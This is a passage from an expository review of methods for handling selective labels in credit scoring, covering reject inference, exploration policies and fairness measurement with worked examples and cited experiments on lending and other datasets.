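The first two terms keep *p* close to *q*. The third, the penalty, lowers *p*, and has more effect when *a* is higher. If *q* is 80% and the lender approves half of such applicants, the best value of *p* for this applicant alone is 67%. Approved applicants with similar files, whose outcomes are real, limit how far the prediction can fall. If the lender approves none of them, the penalty has no effect and *p* stays at 80%. A lender therefore can't learn anything new from the procedure about people it never approves, as Chang and Wiens acknowledge.

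The penalty is meant to improve how a model ranks people when one group gets tested more than another. Lowering the predictions for people whom doctors usually test moves seldom-tested people up the ranking. But a lender that approves everyone whose predicted chance of repayment is above 90% also needs the probabilities to be accurate, and a good ranking doesn't guarantee that.

Chang and Wiens tested the method on simulated and hospital data, not on loans. They scored each model by how often it ranked a randomly chosen sick patient above a healthy one. In a simulation where doctors tested a quarter of patients, the new method's median score was 0.787, compared with 0.657 for treating untested patients as healthy and 0.815 for training only on tested patients. But the new method performed more evenly across groups than training only on tested patients, with a worst-case difference of 0.060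 compared with 0.083, where 0 means equal performance.

They also hid some test results in the records of 5,301 hospital patients and tried to predict sepsis. Their method scored 0.620, almost as high as the 0.633 from a model that had every result, although three of the alternatives had a smaller difference between groups. In the simulations, no method reduced the group difference much when doctors tested few patients, and training only on tested patients was good enough when doctors tested most of them. A lender that refuses nearly everyone is like the doctors who tested few patients, because it has to infer many missing outcomes from the few it observes.

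### Repayment records from other lenders

Some people refused by one lender borrow from another, and a credit bureau may have a record of whether they repaid. These records give the first lender real outcomes, including for people it would never approve. Upstart used such records to match past applicants to similar loans they had taken elsewhere.

The records describe a different loan, though. The other lender may have charged a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely, or lent a smaller amount, which makes it less likely. The textbook chapter also estimates that 10% to 30% of refused applicants have no such record. They may have been refused everywhere, so they could be worse risks than the people who found a loan. *Deep Generative Models for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) adds that some lenders can't afford the data or can't get it.

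Even incomplete records could greatly improve a fairness audit. In the running example, the lender refused 400 people in group A, 40% of whom would have repaid, and 700 in group B, 45% of whom would have repaid. If 80% of the refused applicants in each group had loans elsewhere and repaid at those rates, the lender would know that 128 refused applicants in group A and 252 in group B repaid. It would not know whether the other 80 in group A and 140 in group B would have repaid.

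If it assumes nothing about them, the approval rate among creditworthy applicants is between 72% and 81% in group A and between 42% and 53% in group B, so the gap is at least 19 points. The lender's own repayment records couldn't even show which group had the higher rate. The 19-point minimum depends on repayment elsewhere being a good substitute for repayment on the loan the lender refused.

### An experiment with Australian loans

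Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021), in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, compared extrapolation with training on funded loans alone. A loan is funded if the bank approves it and the applicant accepts the terms. They used 7,414 personal loan applications made to the Commonwealth Bank of Australia between July 2017 and July 2019, all from people with no earlier relationship with the bank. The median loan was for 10,000 Australian dollars. The bank funded 44.9% of the applications, and 2.0% of the funded loans defaulted within five months.

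Coston and colleagues grouped applicants by region instead of race or gender. They classified the quarter of Australian regions that scored worst on a government index as disadvantaged. Applicants from these regions submitted 21.7% of all applications but only 19.7% of funded ones.

Nobody knew whether the unfunded applicants would have repaid, so Coston and colleagues generated artificial outcomes for everyone. They used a separate, larger sample of the bank's applications to fit two random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees. One forest estimated the chance that the bank would fund an application, and the other, fit to the funded loans, estimated the chance of default. They used these probabilities to randomly draw a funding decision and a repayment outcome for each applicant, then hid the outcomes of those who weren't funded. This let them train models on incomplete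 data and test them on all applicants.

They tried two kinds of extrapolation. "Reject inference by extrapolation" keeps the known outcomes of funded applicants and uses predictions for the rest. "Interpolation and extrapolation" uses predictions for everybody, replacing the known outcomes with estimated probabilities. A borrower with a predicted risk of 5% who defaulted would count as 0.05 of a default instead of a whole one. This can reduce noise when defaults are as rare as 2%, but it discards information if the prediction model is poor.

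For each kind of data, they fitted an ordinary model and then used their own algorithm to search among models of similar accuracy for one with a smaller gap between regions. They measured the gap as the difference in average predicted default risk between disadvantaged and other regions, which is closer to demographic parity than to equal opportunity.

Across all applicants in the test set, both kinds of extrapolation ranked risk more accurately than any model trained only on funded loans. Combined with the search algorithm, they also reduced the gap without losing much accuracy. The one funded-only model with a smaller gap used a fairness constraint from a standard software package. Extrapolation also produced smaller gaps than a method that reweighted funded loans, although Coston and colleagues think this may be because the reweighting method's optimization got stuck on a poor solution.

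Testing the same models only on funded applicants made the gap between regions appear smaller for every method, and made the models trained on funded loans appear more accurate than they were. This is probably because the bank had already screened out many of the riskiest people, which made the funded applicants from the two kinds of region more alike. A lender could correct the measured gap without inferring any outcomes, since it can calculate average predicted risk for all applicants from their files alone. But it would need inferred outcomes to check the models' accuracy or to measure equal opportunity.

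One result also shows the risk of seeking fairness on funded loans alone. When the search algorithm used only those loans, it reduced the gap among funded applicants in the training data. But among all test applicants, the resulting model appeared to have a larger gap than the ordinary model. Coston and colleagues attribute this to the usual difficulty of applying a model to new data, though residual unfairness could produce the same pattern.

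The experiment favors extrapolation. The artificial outcomes for unfunded applicants came from a model of funded ones, so rejection was ignorable by construction. Coston and colleagues also filled in the missing outcomes with the same type of random forest, with the same settings, that had generated them. Their results show what lenders can gain from extrapolation when its assumptions hold. Only lending to people like the bank's real rejected applicants can test whether they would have repaid as the model predicted.

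### How inferred outcomes can hide unfairness

Wrong inferences can make a lender's refusals look fairer than they are. Suppose the lender in the running example estimates that 50% of refused applicants in group A and 30% in group B would have repaid, when the true rates are 40% and 45%.

| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved and repaid | 540 | 285 | |
| Refused | 400 | 700 | |
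| Refused, but would have repaid | 160 (40%) | 315 (45%) | |
| Lender's estimate of that number | 200 (50%) | 210 (30%) | |
| True approval rate among creditworthy applicants | 540 of 700 (77.1%) | 285 of 600 (47.5%) | 29.6 points |
| Measured approval rate | 540 of 740 (73.0%) | 285 of 495 (57.6%) | 15.4 points |

The measured gap is about half the true one, although the lender hasn't approved anyone else. The lender wrongly counts 105 creditworthy people in group B as likely defaulters, so they no longer count as people it should have approved. In group A, it wrongly counts 40 likely defaulters as creditworthy, which makes its record there look worse than it is.

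Valdrighi and colleagues give a general formula for this distortion in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*. For each group, let *r* be the share of applicants the lender refused. Let *e* be the estimated repayment rate among refused applicants minus the true rate, and let *s* be the share of the whole group that counts as creditworthy once the lender has filled in the missing outcomes. Then

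measured approval rate = true approval rate × (1 − *re* / *s*)

For group A, *r* is 0.4, *e* is 0.10 and *s* is 0.74, so the lender measures 0.946 times the true rate. For group B, *r* is 0.7, *e* is −0.15 and *s* is 0.495. Because *e* is negative, the lender measures more than the true rate, by a factor of 1.212. The measured gap is the difference between these two measured rates.

In the formula, a group's refusal rate matters as much as the error in the lender's estimates, so equal errors don't cancel out when refusal rates differ. If the lender underestimated repayment among refused applicants by 20 points in both groups, the measured gap would be about 25 points, still smaller than the true one. The measured gap for the lender's current rule is correct if its errors average out to zero among the refused applicants in each group, even if it is wrong about individual people.

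Wrong estimates can also reverse a gap. For accuracy parity, the true figures are 78% for group A and 67% for group B. With the inferred outcomes, they become 74% and 77.5%, so the lender seems to judge group B better. For this measure, Valdrighi and colleagues show that

measured gap = true gap − (*r*_A *e*_A − *r*_B *e*_B)

or 11 − (4 + 10.5) = −3.5 points.

A model trained to reduce the measured gap could therefore do so by making worse predictions about refused applicants. To rule this out for accuracy parity, Valdrighi and colleagues limit the measured gap and the distortion to half the permitted gap each. If the true gap must stay within five points, it is enough for each to be no more than 2.5 points. In the example, the distortion is 14.5 points. The corresponding conditions for equal opportunity become stricter the more the lender overestimates repayment.

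No lender can calculate *e* directly, since it depends on the missing outcomes. Valdrighi and colleagues estimate an upper limit from the model's errors on approved loans, weighted to resemble the refused applicants. They add a margin that shrinks as the lender collects more loans and grows as approved and refused applicants become less alike. The method again requires ignorable rejection and overlap, so the limit is least useful under a strict cut-off.

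### Whether reject inference widens the gap between groups

Researchers have mostly judged reject inference methods by their accuracy. *Reject Inference: Amplifying Bias or Achieving Fairness in Credit Scoring?* notes that the effect of these methods on fairness has received little attention. The study compares extrapolation, hard cut-offs, fuzzy augmentation and parceling using data from Lending Club, an American online lender. It raises the concern that if past decisions rejected a protected group too often, inference could carry that bias into the new model and amplify it.

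By contrast, the extrapolation models of Coston and colleagues predicted lower default risk for applicants from disadvantaged regions than the funded-only models did, which would help those applicants if the bank kept the same cut-off. Chang and Wiens also reduced differences between groups in most of their simulations. But neither result is based on known outcomes of real refused borrowers. The methods Ehrhardt and colleagues tested barely changed how a model ranked applicants, so they probably would not have changed differences between groups much either.

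The choice of method can matter even when the predictions are right. Suppose the lender correctly predicts a 40% chance of repayment for every refused applicant in group A and 45% for every one in group B. Extrapolation would give the true gap of almost 30 points. A hard cut-off at 50% would record all 1,100 refused applicants as defaults, and the measured gap would be zero. A model trained on those records would also learn to predict that similar applicants never repay.

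Inference is most likely to hide unfairness when a lender uses the same model to make decisions and to infer rejected applicants' outcomes. If the model underestimates how likely people in group B are to repay, the lender rejects too many of them, then uses the same low estimates to conclude that most of those it rejected would have defaulted. An auditor could use a different model, as Kozodoi and colleagues do for training, but if both models were trained on the same approved loans, they may make the same mistake.

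## The view that lenders must approve some applicants in order to learn

Supporters of exploration want lenders to approve some applicants the current model would refuse, to see whether they repay. They argue that no calculation can replace unobserved outcomes. Reweighting and extrapolation both start from approved loans, and if those loans include nobody like a refused applicant, the lender has to rely on an assumption it can't test. They conclude that lenders should give every kind of applicant some chance of approval.

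Take the lender that refuses florists because its model gives them an 87% chance of repaying, when 94% would. A hundred florists apply each month. If the lender approved a random 5% of them, it would make about 60 loans to florists in a year, and about 56 would be repaid. With so small a sample, an unlucky year could still leave the estimate below the 90% cut-off. But the lender would keep approving 5% of florists, so bad luck wouldn't permanently end its lending to them, which can happen under a strict cut-off.

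### What an exploring policy makes possible

Kilbertus and colleagues call a policy "exploring" if it gives every kind of applicant some chance of approval, however small. Such a policy guarantees overlap in the lender's future data, which its past decisions may not have provided. A lender could explore without a random draw, for example by approving every twentieth applicant it would otherwise refuse.

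A random draw also makes rejection ignorable. If software picks 5% of florists with a random number, the florists it approves differ from those it refuses only by luck, even in ways the file doesn't record. The lender also knows each applicant's exact chance of approval, because it set that chance. As with weighting, though, applicants who turn the loan down can skew the results.

Suppose the lender in the running example keeps its cut-offs but also approves a random tenth of the people below them, 40 in group A and 70 in group B. If 16 of those in group A and 32 in group B repay, the lender multiplies by ten and estimates that 160 and 320 of the applicants below the cut-offs would have repaid. It then estimates that its cut-offs approve 540 of 700 creditworthy applicants in group A (77%) and 285 of 605 in group B (47%), a gap of 30 percentage points. The true gap is 29.6 points. With so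 few extra loans, the margin of error is about nine points either way, which is still small enough to show that group B has the lower rate.

The lender can estimate the profit of a policy it has never used in the same way. Let *π*₀(*x*) be the chance of approval under the policy that made the loans, and *π*(*x*) the chance under the policy the lender is considering. With *n* applicants in total,

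estimated profit per applicant = (1/*n*) × sum of (*π*(*x*) / *π*₀(*x*)) × (*Y* − *c*)

where the sum covers approved applicants. A repaid loan contributes 1 − *c* and a default −*c*, as before. An applicant with features *x* enters the sum with probability *π*₀(*x*), and dividing by *π*₀(*x*) exactly offsets this, so the estimate is right on average. The estimated gap in equal opportunity is slightly different, because each group's rate is a ratio of two weighted sums, but its error also shrinks as loans accumulate.

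Approving each applicant with 50% probability would make the weights unnecessary, since borrowers would then be a random sample of applicants. Kilbertus and colleagues reject this as too costly or unethical, and prove that a lender doesn't need it. The lender can instead approve everyone the best rule would approve, and each remaining applicant with probability 1/*k*. As *k* grows, this policy gets as close as the lender likes to the best rule while still exploring, but the estimates become noisier as exploration becomes rarer.

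### Learning whom to approve by trial

Most lenders first predict repayment and then apply a cut-off. Kilbertus and colleagues instead adjust the chance of approval directly, looking for the policy with the highest value of

profit − (*λ*/2) × (approval rate in group A − approval rate in group B)²

The number *λ* sets how much weight the lender gives to demographic parity. Because the formula squares the gap, halving the gap removes three-quarters of the penalty. Other fairness measures can replace demographic parity, including ones that depend on repayment.

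The algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with a policy that turns each applicant's features into a chance of approval.
2. Use it for a batch of applicants, drawing each decision at random with that chance, and record which borrowers repay.
3. Reweight these loans by one over the chance of approval, and estimate how small changes to the policy would affect profit and the penalty.
4. Change the policy in the direction that most improves the total, repeat this many times on small samples of the loans, and then use the new policy for the next batch.

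The lender can learn from the latest batch only, or keep adding to a growing file of all past loans.

In the basic version, the chance of approval is a logistic function of a score that the algorithm learns. A score of 1 gives a 73% chance, a score of −1 gives 27% and a score of −5 gives 0.7%. The lender therefore sometimes refuses applicants with high scores, which Kilbertus and colleagues say may seem wasteful to the bank and open to challenge by the applicant. In their "semi-logistic" version, the lender approves everyone with a score of zero or more and decides at random only for lower scores.

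They tested the algorithm on the two simulations described earlier and on records of criminal defendants in Florida, known as the COMPAS data, but not on loans. In the COMPAS test, release from custody stood in for loan approval, and rearrest was the outcome. The algorithm updated its policy 200 times. A strict cut-off on a retrained model did slightly better at first, but the exploring policies soon overtook it. After 100 rounds, they had also made up for this early shortfall, with higher accumulated utility, the equivalent of a lender's total profit. The gap in release rates between white defendants and others was smaller under the exploring policies throughout, even with *λ* set to zero. With a large enough *λ*, the gap disappeared, but utility fell.

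These results favor exploration, although a lender that updated its model monthly would need more than eight years to complete 100 rounds. Kilbertus and colleagues also treated the records as the complete truth, though they acknowledged that the records probably have selective labels too. Exploration also does not always narrow gaps. In the simulation where profitable applicants fell into two separate bands of scores, a more profitable policy could have a larger gap in approval rates, and only the penalty kept the gap down.

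### Approving everyone at first

A lender that explores may treat groups unfairly while it is learning. In *Equal Opportunity in Online Classification with Partial Feedback*, Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues (2019) require the lender to be fair to the whole population of applicants in every round, even at the start, when it knows almost nothing about them. Their main version limits the gap between groups in the false positive rate, the share of would-be defaulters who get a loan. The same results hold for the gap in the share of creditworthy applicants the lender refuses, and equalizing that share across groups is called equal opportunity.

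Their lender starts by approving everyone. This is perfectly fair by either measure, since everyone in both groups gets a loan, and it provides outcomes for all kinds of applicant. The lender uses these outcomes to work out which policies would keep the gap small. It then chooses among those policies with a bandit algorithm, a method for making repeated choices when you see the results of only the options you pick. Each policy is a random mix of at most two rules, such as a strict cut-off used 70% of the time and a lenient one used 30% of the time. The algorithm also gives every applicant at least a small chance of approval.

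The guarantee concerns regret, here the number of extra mistakes the lender makes compared with the best policy whose gap is at most *γ*. Over *T* applicants, regret grows roughly in proportion to √*T*, so the number of extra mistakes per applicant falls toward zero. With high probability, the lender's gap never exceeds *γ* by more than a slack that shrinks as 1/*T*^(1/4). For a million applicants, ignoring constants and logarithms, this means approving about the first 1,000 people, making about 1,000 extra mistakes and allowing about three percentage points of slack.

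A lender that wants less slack has to accept more mistakes. Bechavod and colleagues prove that regret can be about *T*^(2*α*) with slack of about *T*^(−*α*), for any *α* between 1/4 and 1/2. With a million applicants, cutting the slack to one percentage point raises regret to about 10,000 mistakes.

They also prove that no algorithm can achieve a better trade-off in general. Two populations can be almost identical, except that a particular rule is fair in one and slightly unfair in the other. The lender needs about 10,000 outcomes to tell them apart at a precision of one percentage point. Until then, it can be sure of fairness only by approving everyone or refusing everyone, and both policies make many mistakes.

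The guarantee is a theorem, so it doesn't depend on any particular dataset, but a lender can't use it to estimate how many mistakes to expect. Average regret per applicant can't exceed 1, yet one error term in the proof is still far above 1 after a million applicants. The theorem also gives equal weight to a bad loan and a mistaken refusal. A lender that loses nine times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan would have reason to avoid an initial phase of approving everyone.

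### Exploring within a range below the cut-off

Yang, Liu and Naghizadeh (2021), in *Adaptive Data Debiasing through Bounded Exploration*, limit how far below the approval cut-off the lender explores. Each applicant has a single score, and the lender estimates how scores are distributed among repayers and defaulters in each group. It approves everyone above the cut-off, approves applicants between the cut-off and a lower bound with some probability *ε*, and refuses everyone below the bound.

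To set the bound, the lender picks a reference point in its estimate of defaulters' scores, such as the 60th percentile. If the cut-off is at the 90th percentile of those scores, the bound goes at the 30th, so that half of the defaulters in the range should score below the reference point. If more than half of the defaulters the lender observes in that range score below the reference point, its estimate was too high, and it moves the point down. A reference point at the 70th percentile would raise the bound to the 50th, and the lender would not explore as far down.

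Yang and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the true values if the lender keeps exploring and the cut-off stays between the reference points for defaulters and repayers. The proof also assumes that each distribution of scores has a single peak and that the lender knows its shape except for one number, such as the average. A lender that never explores overestimates the typical scores of both repayers and defaulters, because it sees outcomes only for applicants above the cut-off.

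People below the bound have no chance of approval, so this is not an exploring policy as Kilbertus and colleagues define it. To account for these people, the lender assumes it knows the shape of the distribution, which means bounded exploration still depends partly on extrapolation. If a group of creditworthy people had very low scores, and the assumed shape didn't allow for them, the lender would never find out.

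In simulations with bell-shaped distributions, the regret of a lender that never explored grew faster than the number of applicants. A lender that explored at all scores corrected its estimates faster than one whose exploration was bounded, and made fewer mistakes overall. But when Yang and colleagues gave much more weight to mistakes far from the cut-off, the bounded lender did better. *Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (2025) also finds that exploring without a bound leads to larger losses.

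Yang and colleagues then tried the method on two real datasets. On FICO credit scores, it corrected the starting errors for repayers and defaulters in both groups. The other dataset, Adult, contains census-type records, and the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. Starting from a biased estimate based on 2.5% of the data, the method corrected most of the errors. It didn't fully correct the estimate for high earners in the non-white group, because the dataset had only 1,080 of them. Combining several features into a single score also reduced performance by about 5%.

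### Limiting bad loans in every round

*Fair Classification with Partial Feedback* (Keswani, Mehrotra and Celis, 2024) proposes a method that limits the share of loans that may go bad in each round. The lender divides applicants into an "exploit" set, which contains the kinds of people it has approved often enough to judge, and an "explore" set, which contains everyone else. In the exploit set, it approves applicants using a model trained on reweighted loans. In the explore set, it approves a limited number of people at random, and it moves each kind of applicant into the exploit set once it has seen enough of their outcomes.

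Suppose the lender wants at most 15% of its loans to default. It limits defaults in the exploit set to 10% and approves 850 people there. The number of exploratory loans it can then make is

850 × (0.15 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.15) = 50

Even if all 50 of these borrowers default, the total is at most 85 + 50 = 135 defaults out of 900 loans, or 15%.

The lender can choose the 50 by giving everyone in the explore set the same chance or by favoring people its current model rates highly. It can also multiply these chances by each group's share of the explore set, so that it learns faster about groups it has seldom approved. If it wants to explore about the same number of people from each group, it can instead divide them by the group's share of all applicants.

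Keswani and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the lender stays within its limit on bad loans in every round. Within the exploit set, each new model also performs at least about as well for every group as any earlier model did. Eventually, the model does about as well as the best one that meets the limit, and it reaches that level sooner for groups the lender explores more. These guarantees require a starting rule that meets the limit, and the number of applicants per round has to grow in proportion to the number of possible combinations of features. Twenty yes-or-no features give more than a million combinations. If similar applicants repay at similar rates, the lender can group them and needs fewer applicants per round.

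The tests used a newer version of the Adult data, with about 251,000 Californians, and the German Credit data, which has only 1,000 borrowers. In the Adult data, earning more than $50,000 counted as repaying. The starting records came mostly from people with good outcomes, to imitate a cautious lender. Approving someone with a good outcome earned 200, and approving someone with a bad outcome lost 500. The table shows average revenue per round and the average gap between groups in approval rates among people with good outcomes. The groups are white and Black people in the Adult data and men and women in the German data.

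| Method | Adult: revenue (thousands) | Adult: gap (points) | German: revenue (thousands) | German: gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration, no fairness measures | 71.5 | 8 | 6.4 | 8 |
| Exploration, fairness constraint on the model | 73.0 | 8 | 8.3 | 6 |
| Exploration weighted by group | 74.7 | 7 | 9.4 | 8 |
| Both fairness measures | 74.1 | 6 | 8.8 | 6 |
| Fairness constraint, no exploration | 71.1 | 11 | 8.7 | 6 |
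| Kilbertus and colleagues | 44.9 | 9 | 9.7 | 9 |
| Yang and colleagues | −14.7 | 12 | −1.7 | 6 |
| Ideal model trained on everyone's outcomes | 75.7 | 12 | 9.7 | 15 |

On the Adult data, the gap was 11 points with a fairness constraint alone. Adding exploration and both fairness measures cut it to 6 points, with slightly higher revenue. On the German data, the same change made almost no difference. The standard errors are also large, at about 12,000 for the revenue of the four exploration variants on the Adult data and four to eight points for most of the gaps. The experiment therefore gives some support for combining exploration with fairness constraints, but its results are too noisy to rank the four variants reliably.

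The comparison with rival methods is also hard to interpret. Keswani and colleagues attribute the Kilbertus algorithm's low revenue on the Adult data to bad approvals, but on average only 12% of its approvals were bad, compared with 15% for their own method. The Kilbertus algorithm may have earned less because it approved far fewer people, or because it made many of its bad approvals in a few early rounds. On the German data, it matched the revenue of the ideal model, although 24% of its approvals were bad. Yang's method did badly on both datasets, possibly because the data didn't fit the distributions it assumes.

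### When a fairness constraint slows learning

Fairness constraints and exploration can work against each other. Yang and colleagues prove that, in their design, a constraint that lowers a group's cut-off makes the lender learn more slowly about that group. An equal opportunity constraint typically lowers the cut-off for the disadvantaged group.

In the example with a reference point at the 60th percentile of defaulters' scores, the lender explores between the 30th and 90th percentiles. If the constraint lowers the cut-off to the 80th percentile, the lower bound rises to the 40th. The range then covers 40% of defaulters instead of 60%, so the lender needs more applicants to correct its estimate. In the other group, the cut-off rises and the lender learns faster. In the paper's simulations, requiring the same cut-off for both groups reversed this pattern, slowing learning about the majority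 and speeding it up for the minority.

In this design, the lender learns less about a group when it approves more of its members, because it updates its estimates using only a random share *ε* of its loans above the cut-off. Using all of them would bias the estimates upward. When the constraint lowers the cut-off, people just below the old one go from a small chance of approval to certain approval, but the lender discards most of their outcomes. If it reweighted those loans instead, it could use all of them.

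Keswani and colleagues, who do reweight, found that in the first rounds on the Adult data, a model with a fairness constraint approved a larger share of the people with good outcomes than an unconstrained model did. The unconstrained model caught up once exploration had supplied enough data. This fits the argument that a constraint is most useful while a lender knows little about a group. But the constraint covers only the kinds of applicant the lender has already learned to judge. Keswani and colleagues therefore recommend adding fairness to the exploration step too, since that step determines whom the lender learns about next.

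Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their method places no fairness limit on exploration. A lender using it could give many more extra loans to one group than to another, or give one group mostly loans that its members can't repay. The method of Bechavod and colleagues prevents large gaps of this kind on the measure the lender chooses, but they prove a lower bound showing that this restriction leads to extra mistakes.

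### Refusing similar applicants by chance

Exploration can give two people with identical files different decisions at random. Many people would consider that unfair to the one who is refused, and it conflicts with the common idea that lenders should treat similar applicants alike. Measures of fairness between groups don't address this. In an example from Bechavod and colleagues, a lender picks at random, for each applicant, between a rule that approves only women and one that approves only men. Every applicant then has a 50% chance of approval, so the lender satisfies the group measure perfectly even though it ignores everything in the file.

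The semi-logistic policy answers part of the objection. It approves everyone above its line, so applicants already predicted to be good risks aren't subject to chance. Below the line it uses a random draw, which leaves nobody worse off than a strict cut-off in the same place, because that cut-off would have refused them all. Those who lose the draw can still complain of unequal treatment.

This reply doesn't fully cover the method of Keswani and colleagues. Their lender makes room for exploratory loans by setting a stricter limit on defaults among its ordinary approvals (10% instead of 15% in the example). The lender may therefore reject some people it would have approved under the looser limit in order to learn about others.

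Supporters can also point out that a cut-off involves chance too. As in the earlier example of self-employed applicants, a few early defaults can lead a lender to refuse all similar applicants for good. Under an exploring policy, people with the same file at least have the same odds of approval, and those odds can improve as the lender learns. The lender can also rely less on chance over time. Yang and colleagues describe work by Dennis Wei (2021) in which the best policy explores less as learning progresses.

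Replacing the random draw with a fixed rule, such as approving every twentieth applicant, would make decisions predictable to the lender. But it wouldn't satisfy someone who objects to unequal treatment, because the order in which people apply has no more to do with creditworthiness than a random number does.

A lender could instead insist on treating individuals fairly at every step. Bechavod and colleagues note that earlier research on such constraints, which apply to particular pairs of people, needed strong assumptions to get useful guarantees. Even then, some simple rules took exponentially longer to learn. A strict ban on unequal treatment could therefore prolong the mistaken refusals that exploration is meant to correct.

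Approving applicants in order to learn can also harm them. Keswani and colleagues warn that a borrower who can't repay an exploratory loan may end up with worse finances and a badly damaged credit score, while much of the benefit from what the lender learns goes to the lender and later applicants. Favoring applicants the current model rates highly reduces this risk, but the lender then learns less about those it rates lowest. Kilbertus and colleagues acknowledge that some exploring policies may be less acceptable to society than others, and call for research on how to explore ethically.

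## How far rejected applicants differ from approved ones with the same records

Exploration costs lenders money and gives some borrowers loans they can't repay, so it matters how much of what it reveals a lender could have inferred from its existing records. That depends largely on whether rejection is ignorable. If it isn't, refused and approved applicants with the same recorded features would repay at different rates, and the hidden difference between them is

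δ(*x*) = P(*Y* = 1 | *X* = *x*, *D* = 0) − P(*Y* = 1 | *X* = *x*, *D* = 1)

A negative value means refused applicants are worse risks than their files suggest, and a positive value means they are better risks. A lender can't measure the hidden difference from its own loans, because the refused applicants never borrowed. The most direct evidence comes from lenders that approved some applicants they would normally refuse.

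### Where hidden differences come from

Loan officers often have information about applicants that the lender's model doesn't use. In an example from Kozodoi and colleagues, staff refuse an applicant with a good score because of a court judgment against her, which isn't among the model's features. Staff may also suspect fraud, or fail to confirm that an applicant has the job she claims. If the lender records the refusal but not the reason, a later model will treat these applicants like borrowers with the same income and credit history. If the staff were right, the rejected applicants would have repaid less often than those borrowers.

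Applicants' own choices can have the opposite effect. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, point out that a lender sees repayment only if it approves an applicant and she accepts the terms, and that her decision may depend on private information. Suppose a lender randomly approves some self-employed applicants and refuses others with identical files. In each group, half have a 95% chance of repaying and half have an 85% chance. If rival lenders can identify the safer half and offer them better terms, only the riskier half of the approved applicants will take the first lender's loans, and 85% of them will repay. The refused applicants include both halves, so 90% of them would repay, and the hidden difference is +5 points.

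Automation removes hidden differences that come from human lenders' judgement, but not those that come from applicants choosing whether to accept a loan. At the American platform that Coots and colleagues studied, software made every decision, yet only 14.7% of approved applicants in the later data accepted their offers. Software that applies a strict cut-off also removes the overlap between approved and rejected applicants' records, so the lender's predictions for people below the cut-off can be wrong even if there are no hidden differences. Approving applicants at random tests for both problems, although the results don't always show which one is present.

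### Random approvals at a German online lender

Monedo, the German online lender, gave small loans to 1,967 applicants in Spain without scoring them first. Kozodoi and colleagues used these randomly approved loans as a test sample because they include people Monedo would normally have refused. The data also included 39,579 loans that Monedo had approved after scoring and 18,047 refused applications with no outcomes. Each application had 2,409 features, including bank transactions and how long the applicant took to fill in the form. A loan counted as bad if the borrower fell behind for at least three months in a row.

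Of the loans approved after scoring, 39% went bad, compared with 66% of those approved at random. Monedo had historically approved between 20% and 40% of applicants. If those rates applied here and the two samples are comparable, between 73% and 84% of the people it refused would have failed to repay, and roughly one in four to one in six would have repaid.

Monedo rejected people because their files looked worse, so they would have defaulted more often even if applicants with the same records were equally likely to default whether approved or rejected. The gap between 39% and 66% therefore includes the effect of differences visible in the records. Measuring only the difference that the records don't capture would require comparing applicants with the same recorded features, but with 2,409 features, very few match.

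One result suggests that the hidden difference at Monedo was fairly small. Kozodoi and colleagues tried to predict how well a new model would perform on the random sample without using that sample's outcomes. They gave each refused applicant a random outcome, with probabilities based on an existing model's scores, and calculated the new model's performance on approved and refused applicants together. They repeated this many times and averaged the results. Their estimate of the share of bad loans among the applicants the new model ranked safest was typically off by 1.3 percentage points. Testing on approved loans alone gave an error of 3.6 points, and reweighting those loans gave 3.2. A doubly robust estimate, which they had to adapt for credit scoring, had an error of 11.7 points.

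If the refused applicants had been far worse or better risks than their scores implied, filling in their outcomes from those scores should have worked badly. But the match is only for the population as a whole. The scores could have overstated risk for one group and understated it for another, and the errors could have canceled out.

Heckman's correction for unrecorded information brought little or no benefit at Monedo, which Kozodoi and colleagues take as another sign, besides its automated approvals, that rejection there was close to ignorable. This evidence is weak, since Heckman's method also struggles with thousands of features. In their simulations, staff overrode some of a model's decisions using a feature it couldn't see. Heckman's method beat their own once staff overrode more than about a fifth of the decisions, but with no overrides it did worse than ignoring rejected applicants.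 A lender that wrongly assumes that hidden information affected its decisions can therefore make its model worse by correcting for it.

### How much reject inference gained

The random sample also shows how much a lender gains by training on inferred outcomes. In the table, the ranking score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen bad borrower as riskier than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing would score 0.5. The last column gives the share of bad loans among the applicants each model ranked safest, averaged over approval rates from 20% to 40%.

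| Training method | Ranking score | Bad loans among safest applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Approved loans only | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Every refused applicant counted as bad | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Hard cut-off augmentation | 0.803 | 24.6% |
| Heckman's method (best version) | 0.803 | 23.8% |
| Parceling | 0.804 | 24.0% |
| Reweighting | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| Kozodoi and colleagues' method | 0.817 | 22.1% |

The standard methods barely changed the results, and counting every refused applicant as bad made them much worse. Kozodoi and colleagues' own method did best, cutting the share of bad loans by 1.8 percentage points. They tested every method on resamples of the same 1,967 loans from one lender, so the small differences among the middle rows may not carry over to other lenders.

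They conclude that reject inference is "a difficult problem with modest potential to improve scorecard performance". Assuming, among other things, an average loan of $375 and a 50% loss on each default, they estimate that training with their method would earn a lender about $3 more per loan. Using inferred outcomes to evaluate a model and choose a better approval rate would earn about $29 more.

Their method succeeds partly because it leaves most refused applicants out. Before labeling anyone, it discards the refused applicants whose files are least and most similar to those of approved applicants. This step accounted for much of the improvement at Monedo. In their simulated data, the best versions labeled only about 3% to 9% of refused applicants, and labeling more made the model worse because the inferred outcomes were too often wrong.

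A lender can use this method to train a better model but not to measure equal opportunity, which depends on all the refused applicants, including those whose files look nothing like a past borrower's. For those applicants, the lender would have to rely on the predictions that Kozodoi and colleagues found too unreliable for training.

### A second look at refused applicants in South Africa

*Expanding Credit Access* (Karlan and Zinman, 2008) reports an experiment with a South African lender that made four-month loans at an annual rate of 200%. About 3,000 new customers applied at eight branches between September and November 2004. Staff approved 1,405, judged 705 to be clear refusals for reasons such as suspected fraud or very poor credit histories, and classed the other 787 as marginal. Staff then received computer instructions to approve loans for 325 of the marginal applicants, chosen at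 random.

The staff didn't always comply, because part of the branch managers' pay depended on how loans performed. Only 172 of the 325 applicants (53%) got a loan. Of these, 71.5% repaid in full, compared with 76.4% of the customers whom the staff had approved normally. Because there were so few marginal loans, this five-point gap has a margin of error of about seven points.

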